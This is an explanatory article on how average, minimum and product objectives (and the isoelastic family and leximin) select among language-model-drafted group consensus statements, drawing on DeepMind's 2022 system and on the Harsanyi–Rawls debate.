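# Average, Minimum and Product of Predicted Approval as Objectives for Group Consensus Statements

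## How a statement is chosen from predicted approval

A group consensus statement is a short text that sets out a position the members of a group can share despite their different starting views. Mediators and committee chairs have long written such texts by hand, but a large language model can now draft many of them in seconds, so the difficulty is now in choosing among the drafts. One method is to have a second model predict how far each member would agree with each draft, and then combine the predictions by a fixed rule. This rule is the objective, which economists call a social welfare function. It may favour the draft with the highest average predicted approval, the highest predicted approval from its least satisfied member, or the highest product of predicted approvals.

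The method began in 2022 at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick, Sheahan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that turned the written opinions of a small group into one statement. According to the paper, researchers had until then mostly tuned language models to please a single "generic" user. That target doesn't work for political questions, because a text that pleases one participant may annoy another, so the team had to define what it means to please a group.

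### From written opinions to one statement

DeepMind recruited participants in the UK online and put them into groups of four or five. Each group worked through four questions of the form "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Most of the questions came from a language model, which generated 3,500 from 152 hand-written examples. The researchers read them all and kept 2,922, removing those that made no sense, rested on a false premise, needed technical knowledge or seemed likely to provoke extremist views.

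Each participant had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The text box blocked pasting to keep out other people's opinions. The system used three to five opinions at a time to draft statements, excluding any that missed the deadline.

Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, received the question and all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements while the participants waited. The candidates differed because the model chose each word partly at random from the most likely options, and because the researchers shuffled the order of the opinions before each draft. Shuffling also prevented the same participant's opinion from always coming first in the prompt.

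Slides by Bakker (2023), also titled *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, show three opinions on the speed-limit question and the resulting statement. One participant would keep the higher limits but reduce some of the lower ones in built-up areas and enforce them better. Another wanted lower limits throughout, because fast driving pollutes and saves little time. The third thought the limits were mostly fine. The statement calls current limits appropriate, asks for stricter enforcement near schools and other places with many pedestrians, and adds that people should learn more about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution. It includes the second participant's concern about pollution but not the lower limits they wanted. Whether this is a good compromise depends on how one weighs that participant's disappointment against the others'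 satisfaction, so a system that chooses among 16 candidate statements needs a rule for weighing them.

Before it can apply any rule, the system has to predict how much each participant would approve of each candidate statement. It does this with the approval model (called the reward model in the paper), a second copy of Chinchilla with an extra final layer that outputs the predicted approval as a single number instead of words. The model's input is only the question, one participant's opinion and one candidate statement, so it has to run once for every pair of participant and candidate. Five people and 16 candidates require 80 runs, which produce a table of 80 numbers with a row for each person and a column for each candidate.

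The objective then reduces each column to one score, and the candidate with the highest score goes to the group. Drawing many drafts and keeping the best is called reranking, or best-of-N, and here N is 16. No earlier step depends on the objective, so anyone who would rather protect the least satisfied participant than raise the average can change the scoring formula without changing either model.

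Finally, people read the chosen statement and rated their agreement with it from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). They separately rated its quality, also on a seven-point scale.

Choosing statements by predicted approval helped. Bakker and colleagues examined rounds in which the group was split on the question before seeing any draft. Every member at least somewhat agreed with the statement in 40.8% of these rounds when the system reranked drafts by average predicted approval, compared with 31.9% when the same drafting model was used without reranking. The 95% intervals around the two figures overlap slightly, but regression analyses of the individual ratings also favoured the reranked statements.

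### How the approval model learns

The approval model learned from pairs of candidate statements on the same question, where the same person had rated one statement higher than the other. It was not trained to reproduce the agreement ratings themselves.

The researchers first removed inconsistent raters. Every participant had rated each candidate twice, in two different random orders, and the researchers measured the agreement between the two passes with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They dropped everyone below 0.6, which left 1,028 of the 1,524 people in the training data. About a third of the participants therefore had no influence on what the model learned about approval, and some of them may have been undecided on the question rather than clicking at random.

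Suppose a remaining participant gave one statement a 6 and another a 3. The approval model computes a score for each from that participant's opinion; write $r_w$ for the score of the statement the participant preferred and $r_l$ for the other. Training then adjusts the model so as to reduce

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the two scores into a probability that the participant prefers the first statement. If the preferred statement scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12, the loss is about 2.13, and the adjustment moves the two scores towards the right order. From thousands of pairs from many people, the model learns how the kinds of statement that appeal to a person depend on the kind of opinion they wrote.

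Comparing ratings within one person avoids the problem that people use a seven-point scale differently, so that one participant's 5 may express the same warmth as another's 6. But a pair rated 7 and 1 enters the formula exactly as a pair rated 5 and 3 does, so the model gets no direct information about how strong a preference was. And because the loss depends only on the gap $r_w - r_l$, adding the same constant (the offset) to all of one participant's scores would leave it unchanged. This becomes a problem when an objective has to compare one participant's score with another's.

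DeepMind collected the data in two rounds. In the first, people rated statements from the base Chinchilla model, guided only by a prompt. In the second, they rated statements from models trained on the first round's data. The rounds yielded 6,639 and 3,795 pairs of rated statements, 10,434 in all. Because the same statement appears in many pairs, there are fewer than 10,434 independent observations. The team had to stop training before one full pass through the data because the model was already starting to overfit.

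Bakker and colleagues are not quite consistent about which pairs they left out of training. In the main text, they report excluding only ties. In the appendix, they report excluding every pair whose ratings differed by one point or less, because this made training faster and predictions better, even on test pairs that included one-point differences. The appendix is more detailed, so it is probably the account to follow. If so, the approval model learned only from clear preferences and had to extrapolate to slight ones.

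On questions not used in training, the approval model was better than six simple baselines at picking the statement a participant preferred. The baselines included always picking the longer statement and picking the one that shared the most words with the participant's own opinion. The second round of data improved the model's accuracy by only about 1%, which is one reason the team stopped collecting data after two rounds.

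### The three objectives and the family they belong to

Write $u_i$ for the predicted approval of participant $i$ and $n$ for the number of participants.

The utilitarian objective is to choose the candidate with the highest average predicted approval, which for a group of fixed size is also the one with the highest total. A point of approval counts the same whichever participant it comes from, so a large gain for one participant can outweigh small losses to several others.

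The egalitarian objective scores each candidate by the predicted approval of the worst-off participant, the one with the lowest predicted approval of that candidate, and selects the candidate with the highest score. It is also called maximin, or Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls. The worst-off participant can differ between candidates.

The Nash objective, which DeepMind calls Bernoulli-Nash, picks the candidate with the highest product of predicted approvals. The product depends on proportional changes, so raising one participant's predicted approval from 1 to 2 doubles the score, as does raising another's from 4 to 8. If one participant's predicted approval is close to zero, it pulls the product towards zero however high the others are. The product is greatest when utilities are "both high *and* equal" (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026, *Optimal Voting*).

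All three are settings of one formula, the isoelastic family, which DeepMind used to move smoothly from one objective to another:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{\,1-\alpha} + u_2^{\,1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{\,1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the inequality aversion. At $\alpha = 0$ the exponents are 1 and the formula is the plain average. At $\alpha = 1$ it breaks down as written, since $1/(1-\alpha)$ would divide by zero, but it has a limit there. Put $s = 1-\alpha$ and let $s$ shrink. Then $u_i^{\,s}$ approaches $1 + s\log u_i$, and the logarithm of $W_\alpha$ approaches the average of the $\log u_i$. So $W_1$ is the geometric mean,

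$$W_1 = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i\right)^{1/n},$$

which puts candidates in the same order as the product itself, because taking the $n$-th root never changes which of two positive numbers is larger.

Above 1 the exponent $1-\alpha$ is negative, so the smallest approvals make the largest contributions to the sum, and the more so the higher $\alpha$ goes. One can bound how close this comes to the minimum: for $\alpha > 1$,

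$$u_{\min} \;\le\; W_\alpha \;\le\; n^{1/(\alpha-1)}\, u_{\min}.$$

As $\alpha$ goes to infinity the factor on the right goes to 1, and $W_\alpha$ becomes the minimum.

As $\alpha$ increases, a candidate's score falls from the average predicted approval toward the minimum, and most of the drop happens at fairly low values of $\alpha$. For example, a candidate with predicted approvals of 1, 4 and 7 has an average of 4 and a geometric mean of 3.04. Its score is 2.15 at $\alpha = 2$, 1.31 at $\alpha = 5$, and 1.06 at $\alpha = 20$, by which point the two more satisfied participants hardly affect it.

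The same family also appears in the literature as the power mean, with parameter $p = 1-\alpha$. The average is then $p = 1$, the product is $p = 0$, and the minimum is the limit as $p$ goes to minus infinity. Armstrong and Mattei use this form to ask which voting rules yield the most welfare. They also consider $p > 1$, which corresponds to negative $\alpha$. As $p$ increases, the score approaches the approval of the best-off participant. They include these values mainly for completeness, remarking that they largely represent unfairness.

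*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) cites a result by Cousins that the weighted power means are the only functions that satisfy a certain set of axioms, which gives some reason to choose an objective from this family. The weights can make some participants count for more than others, but DeepMind weighted everyone equally. Someone who accepts the axioms and wants equal weights only has to choose one number, the exponent.

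The formula needs positive inputs. Armstrong and Mattei assume that every utility is above zero, but an approval model doesn't guarantee this, and the slides by Bakker show its scores on a range from −10 to 10. An average or a minimum still makes sense with negative scores, but a product doesn't, because the scores of two participants who each rate a statement at −5 would multiply to +25.

### Where the objective entered the 2022 system

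DeepMind used the objective mainly to rerank the 16 candidates that the drafting model had produced. It did not train separate utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash models.

The team also used $\alpha$ when collecting data. When the system selected candidates for people to rate during training, the team drew $\alpha$ at random from a log-normal distribution, which covers only positive numbers. Bakker and colleagues wanted ratings of statements from across the whole range of objectives, so that the models would not be suited to only one of them. Because a log-normal draw is never exactly zero or infinite, the sampling could approach the pure average and the pure minimum but never reach them. Selection by *predicted* approval can only have started in the second round, because there was no approval model before then.

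The objective also played a smaller role in the prompts. For some drafts, the researchers gave Chinchilla three worked examples, each with a question, some opinions and an earlier statement. They ranked the earlier statements by the objective in use and drew each example from the top ten.

The team used a different criterion to fine-tune the drafting model, that is, to train it further on selected examples. They kept statements that participants had rated highly for quality, whatever their ratings for agreement, since a participant can find a statement clear and well made and still reject it. According to the appendix, a statement needed a mean quality rating above 5, "Somewhat Good Quality", which worked best of the cut-offs the researchers tried between 4 and 6. That left 1,525 statements from the first round and 2,355 from the second. (The main text gives the cut-off as 6, which the appendix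 gives for the validation set.) The objective could affect the drafting model only indirectly, by influencing which statements participants rated.

The three objectives in the 2022 system were three ways of choosing from the same 16 drafts. The model that wrote the drafts had learned to write well rather than to please the average reader or the unhappiest one. If none of the 16 was acceptable to a lone dissenter, the egalitarian objective could not produce one that was. This limits how much the statements chosen under each objective can differ, and when the team compared the objectives on real groups, the expected differences did not appear.

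DeepMind's successor system, the Habermas Machine, replaced these objectives with a vote. It ranks the candidate statements for each participant by predicted approval, then combines the rankings as in a ranked-choice election. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on more than 5,000 people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain the change by saying that a social welfare function relies on the "questionable assumption" that one can weigh the strength of one person's preference directly against another's. Blair and Larson (2025) still use welfare functions in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*. They maximise the minimum when the group needs a single statement, and the product when the outcome may be a lottery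 over statements, in which each statement has a set probability of being chosen.

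## What the average, the minimum and the product each choose

Take a group of five participants and three candidate statements, and let each predicted approval be the probability that the participant would endorse the statement. (An approval model's raw scores are not probabilities, and converting them takes further assumptions.)

| Statement | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | Average | Minimum | Product |
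|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | **0.78** | 0.20 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** | 0.078 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | **0.162** |

The average picks A, which four participants would very probably endorse and the fifth would probably reject. The minimum picks B, which everyone is lukewarm about. The product picks C, which lowers predicted approval by 0.15 for each of the first four participants compared with A but raises it from 0.20 to 0.45 for the fifth.

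Because the approvals here are probabilities, five times the average is the expected number of endorsements, which is 3.9 for A, 3.55 for C and 3 for B. The product is the chance that all five participants endorse the statement, provided that their decisions are independent. The minimum is an upper limit on the chance of unanimity, because unanimity requires the endorsement of the least likely supporter. The chance equals this limit only if everyone else endorses the statement whenever the least likely supporter does. A group that wants unanimity above all therefore has a reason to use the product if its members react independently, and the minimum if their reactions are linked in this way. In a polarised group, one member's endorsement may make another's less likely, and then neither the product nor the minimum gives the chance of unanimity.

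If C's first four approvals stay the same, the fifth must exceed 0.80 for C to beat A under the average. A fifth approval of 0.41 is enough under the product, and anything above 0.20 is enough under the minimum.

The inequality aversion $\alpha$ connects these cases. The next table gives $W_\alpha$ for the three statements.

| α | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 0.780 | 0.600 | 0.710 | A |
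| 0.8 | 0.705 | 0.600 | 0.698 | A |
| 0.9 | 0.693 | 0.600 | 0.697 | C |
| 1 (product) | 0.681 | 0.600 | 0.695 | C |
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.600 | 0.677 | C |
| 5 | 0.298 | 0.600 | 0.612 | C |
| 6 | 0.276 | 0.600 | 0.592 | B |
| ∞ (minimum) | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.450 | B |

B scores 0.6 at every $\alpha$ because everyone approves of it equally. As $\alpha$ rises, the choice moves from A to C at about 0.87 and from C to B at about 5.6. The product ($\alpha = 1$) is close to the first boundary, so a slightly lower inequality aversion would have selected A. The second boundary is much further away, so someone unsure whether $\alpha$ should be 1 or 4 would get C either way.

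### The rate of exchange between participants

An objective has to set a price at which one participant's approval substitutes for another's. For any finite $\alpha$, the price comes from differentiating the score with respect to one participant's approval:

$$\frac{\partial W_\alpha}{\partial u_i} = \frac{1}{n}\, W_\alpha^{\,\alpha}\, u_i^{-\alpha}.$$

The factor $W_\alpha^{\,\alpha}/n$ is the same for everybody, so a small gain for participant $i$ counts in proportion to $u_i^{-\alpha}$. Dividing the expression for $i$ by the one for $j$ gives the rate of exchange,

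$$\frac{\partial W_\alpha/\partial u_i}{\partial W_\alpha/\partial u_j} = \left(\frac{u_j}{u_i}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

In *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2021) interpret the ratio as the number of units the better-off person $j$ must lose to offset a one-unit gain for person $i$.

Under the average, the exponent is 0, so the rate is always 1. Equal weights are still a value judgement, as Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* about every unweighted average that a learning system maximises.

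Under the product, a point of approval for participant $i$ is weighted by $1/u_i$. The weight is 5 for someone at 0.20 and 1.11 for someone at 0.90, so a point for the first person counts as much as four and a half points for the second. At $\alpha = 2$ it counts as much as about 20 points, and at $\alpha = 5$ about 1,800. Under the minimum, no gain for the better-off participant can make up for a loss to the worse-off one. Only the lowest approval counts, and raising it improves the score only until it reaches the next lowest.

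These rates hold only for small changes, and moving from one statement to another is rarely a small change. For the product, the effect of a whole move can be calculated with ratios. Going from A to C multiplies the fifth participant's approval by 2.25. It multiplies the first two approvals by 0.842 each and the next two by 0.833 each, or 0.492 for the four together. The product is therefore multiplied by 2.25 × 0.492 = 1.108, a gain of 11%. Applying the starting rates to the entire move would make the fifth participant's gain count for nearly twice as much as the others' losses. The actual margin is much smaller because each point the fifth participant gains raises the product by a smaller percentage than the last, while each point the others lose lowers it by a larger one. Going from C to B multiplies the fifth approval by 1.33 and the other four together by 0.36, so the product falls by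 more than half.

Chen and Hooker complain that $\alpha$ has no apparent interpretation outside the formula, which leaves a practitioner with little basis for choosing a value. The rate of exchange offers a partial solution, because a practitioner can ask the people responsible how many points they would take from someone at 0.90 to give one point to someone at 0.20. If they answer $r$, then $\alpha = \log r / \log 4.5$, so an answer of 10 gives an $\alpha$ of about 1.5. Their answers for other pairs of approvals may well give different values, and then no single $\alpha$ describes what they want.

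### What each objective guarantees and permits

Maximizing the average selects the statement with the highest total approval. This statement is always Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other statement is better for someone and worse for nobody, because any such statement would have a higher total. *Equity, Fairness and Multicriteria Optimization* contrasts the sum with the minimum, which may need "some additional refinement" to guarantee Pareto optimality.

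Maximizing the average gives individual participants very little protection. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018), by Ulle Endriss, gives the example of two people for whom utilities of 101 and 0 rank above utilities of 50 and 50. Capping approval at 1 limits this somewhat, but a group of five can still average 0.80 with four approvals of 1 and one of 0. In larger groups, smaller gains per person can outweigh one person's loss. When one participant's approval drops from 0.90 to 0.20, the average still rises if the others each gain more than 0.175 in a group of five, or just over 0.0007 in a group of a thousand.

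The minimum protects the worst-off participant no matter how much approval the others lose. Choosing B over C raises the fifth participant's approval by 0.15 and lowers the other four's by a total of 0.70. The minimum would also choose B over a statement with approvals of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.59, because B's lowest approval is 0.01 higher.

Chen and Hooker show how this arises when dividing a budget. Suppose one patient has an incurable disease and benefits very little from each unit of money. Maximising the minimum equalises benefits, so this patient receives nearly the whole budget and everyone else drops to the low level that this patient can reach. If the budget is 100, four patients gain 1 per unit spent and a fifth gains 0.01, then each ends up with a benefit of 0.96 and the fifth receives 96 of the 100 units. The equivalent in a set of drafts is a participant whose approval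 rises only in response to drastic concessions.

The price of fairness is the share of the best possible total that the fair choice gives up. It is 23% for B, whose total is 3.0 instead of 3.9, and 9% for C. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) cites worst-case bounds under which the loss from maximising the minimum may approach 100% as the number of people grows. It also cites a construction, under more restrictive assumptions, whose total comes close to the best possible, so the worst case need not be typical. With a short list of statements, though, the loss can be large even in a small group. If one draft scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.01 among five people and another scores 0.02 for everyone, maximising the minimum selects the second and loses 98% of the total.

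Maximizing the product guarantees the worst-off participant a minimum level of approval, but a low one. Suppose every participant's approval of some candidate is at least $t$. That candidate's product is at least $t^n$, so the winner's product is too. Since no approval exceeds 1, the winner's lowest approval is at least its product, and therefore at least $t^n$. With B on the list, $t$ is 0.6, so the minimum is 0.078 for a group of five and only 0.006 for a group of ten. In the group of five, a statement with four approvals of 1 and one of 0.08 would beat B.

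The next table lists these floors alongside the rates of exchange. The floor is the lowest approval that one of five participants could have for the chosen statement when B is also available.

| Objective | Value of a point at 0.20, in points at 0.90 | Floor when B is available |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Product (α = 1) | 4.5 | 0.08 |
| α = 2 | 20 | 0.23 |
| α = 6 | 8,300 | 0.44 |
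| Minimum (α = ∞) | unlimited | 0.60 |

The protection the product gives depends on the scale having an upper limit. Chen and Hooker point out that for two people it rates $(s, s)$ as equal to $(s^2/T, T)$, however large $T$ is. On an unbounded scale, one person's enthusiasm could therefore make up for almost complete rejection by the other. Above $\alpha = 1$ there is a floor even without an upper limit. At $\alpha = 2$, the less satisfied person cannot drop below half of $s$ without lowering the score. Chen and Hooker add that the anomaly does not arise below $\alpha = 1$, but this is little reassurance, because a finite gain for one person can then make up for another's zero.

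It is hard to find a rule that never sacrifices a badly-off participant for tiny gains to many and never sacrifices many for a tiny gain to one. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (2010), by Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden, shows that a rule must give the worst-off full priority if it meets two conditions. It must not let tiny gains to the well-off justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off, and its verdict must stay the same when the whole group is copied several times over. Sakamoto (2025) proves the conflict in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, and the proof is given below with numbers added.

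Suppose a committee accepts two modest judgements about predicted approval. It would lower one participant from 0.30 to 0.29 to raise four others from 0.70 to 0.75, and it would take 0.01 from each well-satisfied participant, however many there are, to raise a badly-off one by 0.10. If the group is copied a hundred times, the first judgement implies that 100 people at 0.29 and 400 at 0.75 are better than 100 at 0.30 and 400 at 0.70. The second implies that it is better still to raise one of the hundred by 0.10 and lower each of the 400 by 0.01. Sharing that 0.10 equally among the hundred gives each of them 0.001, and nobody who favours equality can object to the sharing. After six rounds of transfer and sharing, the hundred are at 0.296 and the 400 are at 0.69, so everyone is worse off than at the start even though the committee approved every step.

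The average avoids the contradiction by violating the second judgement, and the minimum by violating the first. The product also violates the second, but only when enough people lose approval. Under the product, raising one person from 0.29 to 0.39 outweighs lowering up to 22 others from 0.75 to 0.74, but not 23. So in groups of four or five, like those DeepMind used, the product favours the badly-off participant in this trade, while in an assembly of several hundred it favours the majority. The choice of objective therefore depends partly on group size. Sakamoto avoids the contradiction by counting the proportion of the group that gains rather than the number. This gives some weight to both concerns, but the result may then change when the group is copied.

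### Ties under the minimum, and leximin

A fourth statement, D, has approvals of 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.60. Four participants like it much better than B, and the fifth likes both equally. D wins easily under the average and the product. Under the minimum, B and D tie at 0.60, and a program that breaks ties by taking the first candidate listed would return B. The minimum satisfies the weak Pareto principle, which requires a statement to rank higher if it is better for everyone, but not the strong version, which requires this even if the statement is better for only some and worse for none.

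A participant who dislikes everything causes a more troublesome kind of tie. Suppose a sixth person joins the group with an approval of 0.10 for every statement. All four candidates then tie under the minimum, at 0.10. The rankings under the average and the product don't change, because the newcomer adds the same amount to every total and multiplies every product by the same factor. Endriss calls this property separability, meaning that people who are indifferent between two options should not affect which of them wins. In Endriss's example of how the minimum violates it, utilities of (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) tie, but if the first person gains 10 in both cases, the first option wins.

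Leximin fixes both problems. It compares the lowest approvals first and moves to the next lowest whenever there is a tie. Sorted from the lowest, B is (0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60) and D is (0.60, 0.85, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90). Their lowest approvals tie, so D wins on the second lowest. With the sixth participant present, all the candidates tie at 0.10, so leximin ranks them by the other five participants' approvals, just as it would without the sixth.

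For a list of 16 drafts, leximin takes a few lines of code that sort each draft's approvals and compare the sorted lists. Endriss notes that on a continuous scale, no formula can reproduce leximin as a single score for every possible set of approvals. With a finite list of candidates, however, a large enough inequality aversion gives the same choice. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) proves this for a closely related family of welfare functions. The required value can be very large. For example, $\alpha$ has to be about 97 to prefer B over the statement with four approvals of 0.99 and one of 0.59. Sorting is simpler and avoids the numerical problems that such exponents can cause.

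Leximin has a much smaller effect than the D example suggests if the predictions are continuous. Scores with many decimal places almost never tie, and if D's lowest approval were 0.5999 instead of 0.60, leximin would pick B, as the minimum does. Chen and Hooker make the same point about budgets. Under leximin, resources that the minimum would leave unused are distributed, but equality still requires a large sacrifice. Ties are common with whole-number ratings on a seven-point scale, and leximin is clearly the better rule there. With continuous predictions, one can round the approvals before comparing them so that differences smaller than the model's likely error count as ties, but two nearly equal approvals can still round to different values.

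A theoretical result from Sakamoto explains why leximin remains so strict. Sakamoto considers the principle that for any gain to a worse-off person, there is some loss small enough that the gain justifies imposing it on any number of better-off people. Leximin, which gives the worst-off absolute priority, is the only rule that satisfies this moderate-sounding principle together with three other requirements: the verdict doesn't depend on who is who, the strong Pareto principle holds, and copying the group doesn't change the verdict.

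### When the objectives must agree

The choice of objective matters only if the objectives select different candidates from the list. In the simplest case where they select the same one, every participant prefers one statement to all the others, so that statement has the highest average, minimum and product.

The three objectives can also agree when participants disagree about the candidates. Adding up a statement's approvals from lowest to highest gives a series of running totals. If one statement's totals are at least as high as another's at every position, it has generalized Lorenz dominance over the other, and none of the objectives can rank it lower. Neither A nor C dominates the other. The running totals are 0.20, 1.10, 2.00, 2.95 and 3.90 for A and 0.45, 1.20, 1.95, 2.75 and 3.55 for C, so C is ahead for the first two and A for the last three.

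The first running total is the minimum and the last is the sum, so two of the objectives are easy to check. For the product, take $\varepsilon$ from a participant at $v$ and give it to one at $u$, where $u$ is lower and the gap between them is larger than $\varepsilon$. Their joint contribution becomes

$$(u+\varepsilon)(v-\varepsilon) = uv + \varepsilon\,(v-u-\varepsilon),$$

which is larger than $uv$. The average stays the same under such a transfer and the minimum never falls. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives a theorem that Lorenz dominance is the smallest transitive relation respecting both Pareto improvements and equalising transfers of this kind. More generally, *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) describes respect for this dominance as the fundamental property of concave welfare functions,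 those in which further gains to the same person never count for more. Every setting of $\alpha$ from 0 upwards therefore respects it.

Suppose a fourth statement, E, has approvals of 0.85, 0.85, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.62. Its running totals are 0.62, 1.42, 2.22, 3.07 and 3.92, higher than those of A, B and C at every position. E wins under all three objectives, with an average of 0.784, a minimum of 0.62 and a product of 0.287. Yet the first four participants all prefer A to E, so A would win a straight vote between the two by four to one.

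The average and the minimum together do not determine which statement the product favors. Suppose one statement has approvals of 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 1 and 1, and another has 0.28, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.65. The first has the higher average (0.580 against 0.576) and the higher minimum, but its product is only 0.027, against 0.050 for the second, because three participants have low approval instead of one. As $\alpha$ rises from 0, the choice switches to the second statement before 0.1 and switches back at about 17. So although the product's rate of exchange lies between those of the average and the minimum, it can favor a statement that is worse on both. This cannot happen with two participants, because the only running totals from the lowest approval up are then the minimum and the sum.

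If approvals were only yes or no, coded as 1 and 0, the average and leximin would both rank statements by the number of people who said yes. The minimum and the product would both be 1 if everyone said yes and 0 otherwise, so they would be much less informative.

Lorenz dominance is sufficient for the three objectives to agree, but they often agree without it. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) generated about a million random scenarios with three groups, three proposals and outcomes between 1 and 101. The sum and the product picked different proposals in 17% of them, but in only 0.8% when the outcomes were limited to 1, 51 or 101. In existing datasets, the two disagreed in 15% of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, which lists values for and against an action, but in only 0.7% of cases from Moral Machine, a collection of judgements about dilemmas for self-driving cars.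 Moore and colleagues call these figures ballpark estimates because the rate of disagreement varies so much with the shape of the input.

The objectives may disagree less over drafts from one language model than over random numbers. If the drafts differ mainly in how clear and sensible they are, nearly everyone will prefer the same one, and the choice of objective will hardly matter. If the drafts differ in whose position they adopt, as A and C do, the objective can decide which is chosen. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker and colleagues suspected that their own objectives had largely coincided, because even the statements with the highest predicted average raised the approval of the least satisfied members.

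## Arguments and experiments on which compromise is fair

When the average, the minimum and the product select different statements, which one is fairest can't be determined by arithmetic alone. Philosophers and economists have argued about the same three rules for decades, mostly with income, rights and medical care in mind. An argument that works for medical care may not work for consensus statements, because going without medicine harms people whatever they think of the decision, while people who dislike a statement can often just say so and carry on.

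### Harsanyi's case for the average

The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, starts from the difference between a personal preference and a moral judgement. A wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism for the money it brings is expressing a personal preference. To judge capitalism and socialism morally, the capitalist would have to choose between them as if they had the same chance, $1/n$, of taking the place of each of the $n$ members of society. A rational person choosing under uncertainty maximises expected utility, which here is

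$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\,u_i,$$

and that is simply the average.

Imagining oneself in someone's place includes imagining having their tastes. When judging a fish-rich diet for a student dormitory, one should consider the students' taste for fish rather than one's own. An approval model does something similar when it predicts each participant's approval from that participant's opinion.

Members of a real group know which opinion is theirs, so for them the equal chance of being any member is imaginary. Harsanyi allows for this, since he holds that equal probabilities can express either ignorance or the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight from the start.

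The argument applies best when predicted approvals are probabilities of endorsement. In the earlier example, statement A's five approvals are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.20, and statement B's are all 0.60. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five participants has a 78% chance of endorsing A and a 60% chance of endorsing B. If they care only about whether they endorse the statement, they should choose A however cautious they are, because there are only two possible outcomes and A makes the better one more likely.

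The impartial observer argument carries over less well when approval is a matter of degree. Suppose one draft would get ratings of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and a milder draft would get a 5 from everyone. The first draft has the higher average rating, 5.8 compared with 5. But people may care little about the difference between a 5 and a 7, and a great deal about avoiding a statement they would rate 1. If a rating of 7 has a utility of 1, a 5 has a utility of 0.9 and a 1 has a utility of 0, then the first draft's average utility is 0.8 and the milder draft's is 0.9, so the impartial observer should choose the milder draft.

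Harsanyi's argument supports averaging utilities, so applying it to approval requires knowing how approval relates to utility. Harsanyi infers utilities from gambles. A person who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5. Rawls objected that such choices only reveal a person's attitude to gambling, which has no moral significance. Harsanyi replied that they reveal how much the person cares about each prize. DeepMind did not train its approval model on gambles or any other measure of how much people cared. If utility were the logarithm of predicted approval, Harsanyi's argument would support the product, because averaging the logarithms ranks candidates in the same order as multiplying the approvals.

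The case for the average is stronger when a group discusses many questions and a different member dissents each time. Suppose five questions each have a statement like A and a different dissenter. Each participant's approval then averages 0.78 across the five questions, compared with 0.60 if the group always chose statements like B. Everyone gains, although each question leaves someone at 0.20. If the same person dissents every time, that person's approval stays at 0.20, and the equal chance of being anyone does not make up for it.

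### Rawls's case for the minimum

John Rawls uses a similar thought experiment but reaches a different answer. In his "original position", people agree on the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents, wealth or convictions. Rawls argues that they should compare the worst place each set of principles could put them in and choose the set whose worst place is best, without guessing at their chances of ending up in each place.

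Harsanyi replies that nobody could live by this rule. Suppose a New Yorker can have a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so the rule forbids that choice however safe the flight is. It would also forbid crossing a street. Refusing to estimate probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because a person who follows the rule still acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five participants has a 20% chance of being the one who rejects statement A. They would maximize their expected approval by choosing A, since B is better only if that chance is above 45%.

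Harsanyi also applies the rule to a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under Rawls's principle, the doctor would treat the cancer patient, who is worse off. To maximize the average, the doctor would treat the otherwise healthy patient, who would benefit more.

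According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls thought the maximin rule was rational only under three conditions: there is little or no basis for estimating probabilities, the option with the best worst case is good enough that one cares little about gaining more, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes. He later gave the condition about probabilities only a minor role. People in the original position also choose the basic structure of their society permanently, with their liberties and deepest convictions at stake, and can't renegotiate if it goes badly. Rawls argues that caution under those circumstances is as reasonable as buying insurance, even for someone who enjoys taking risks.

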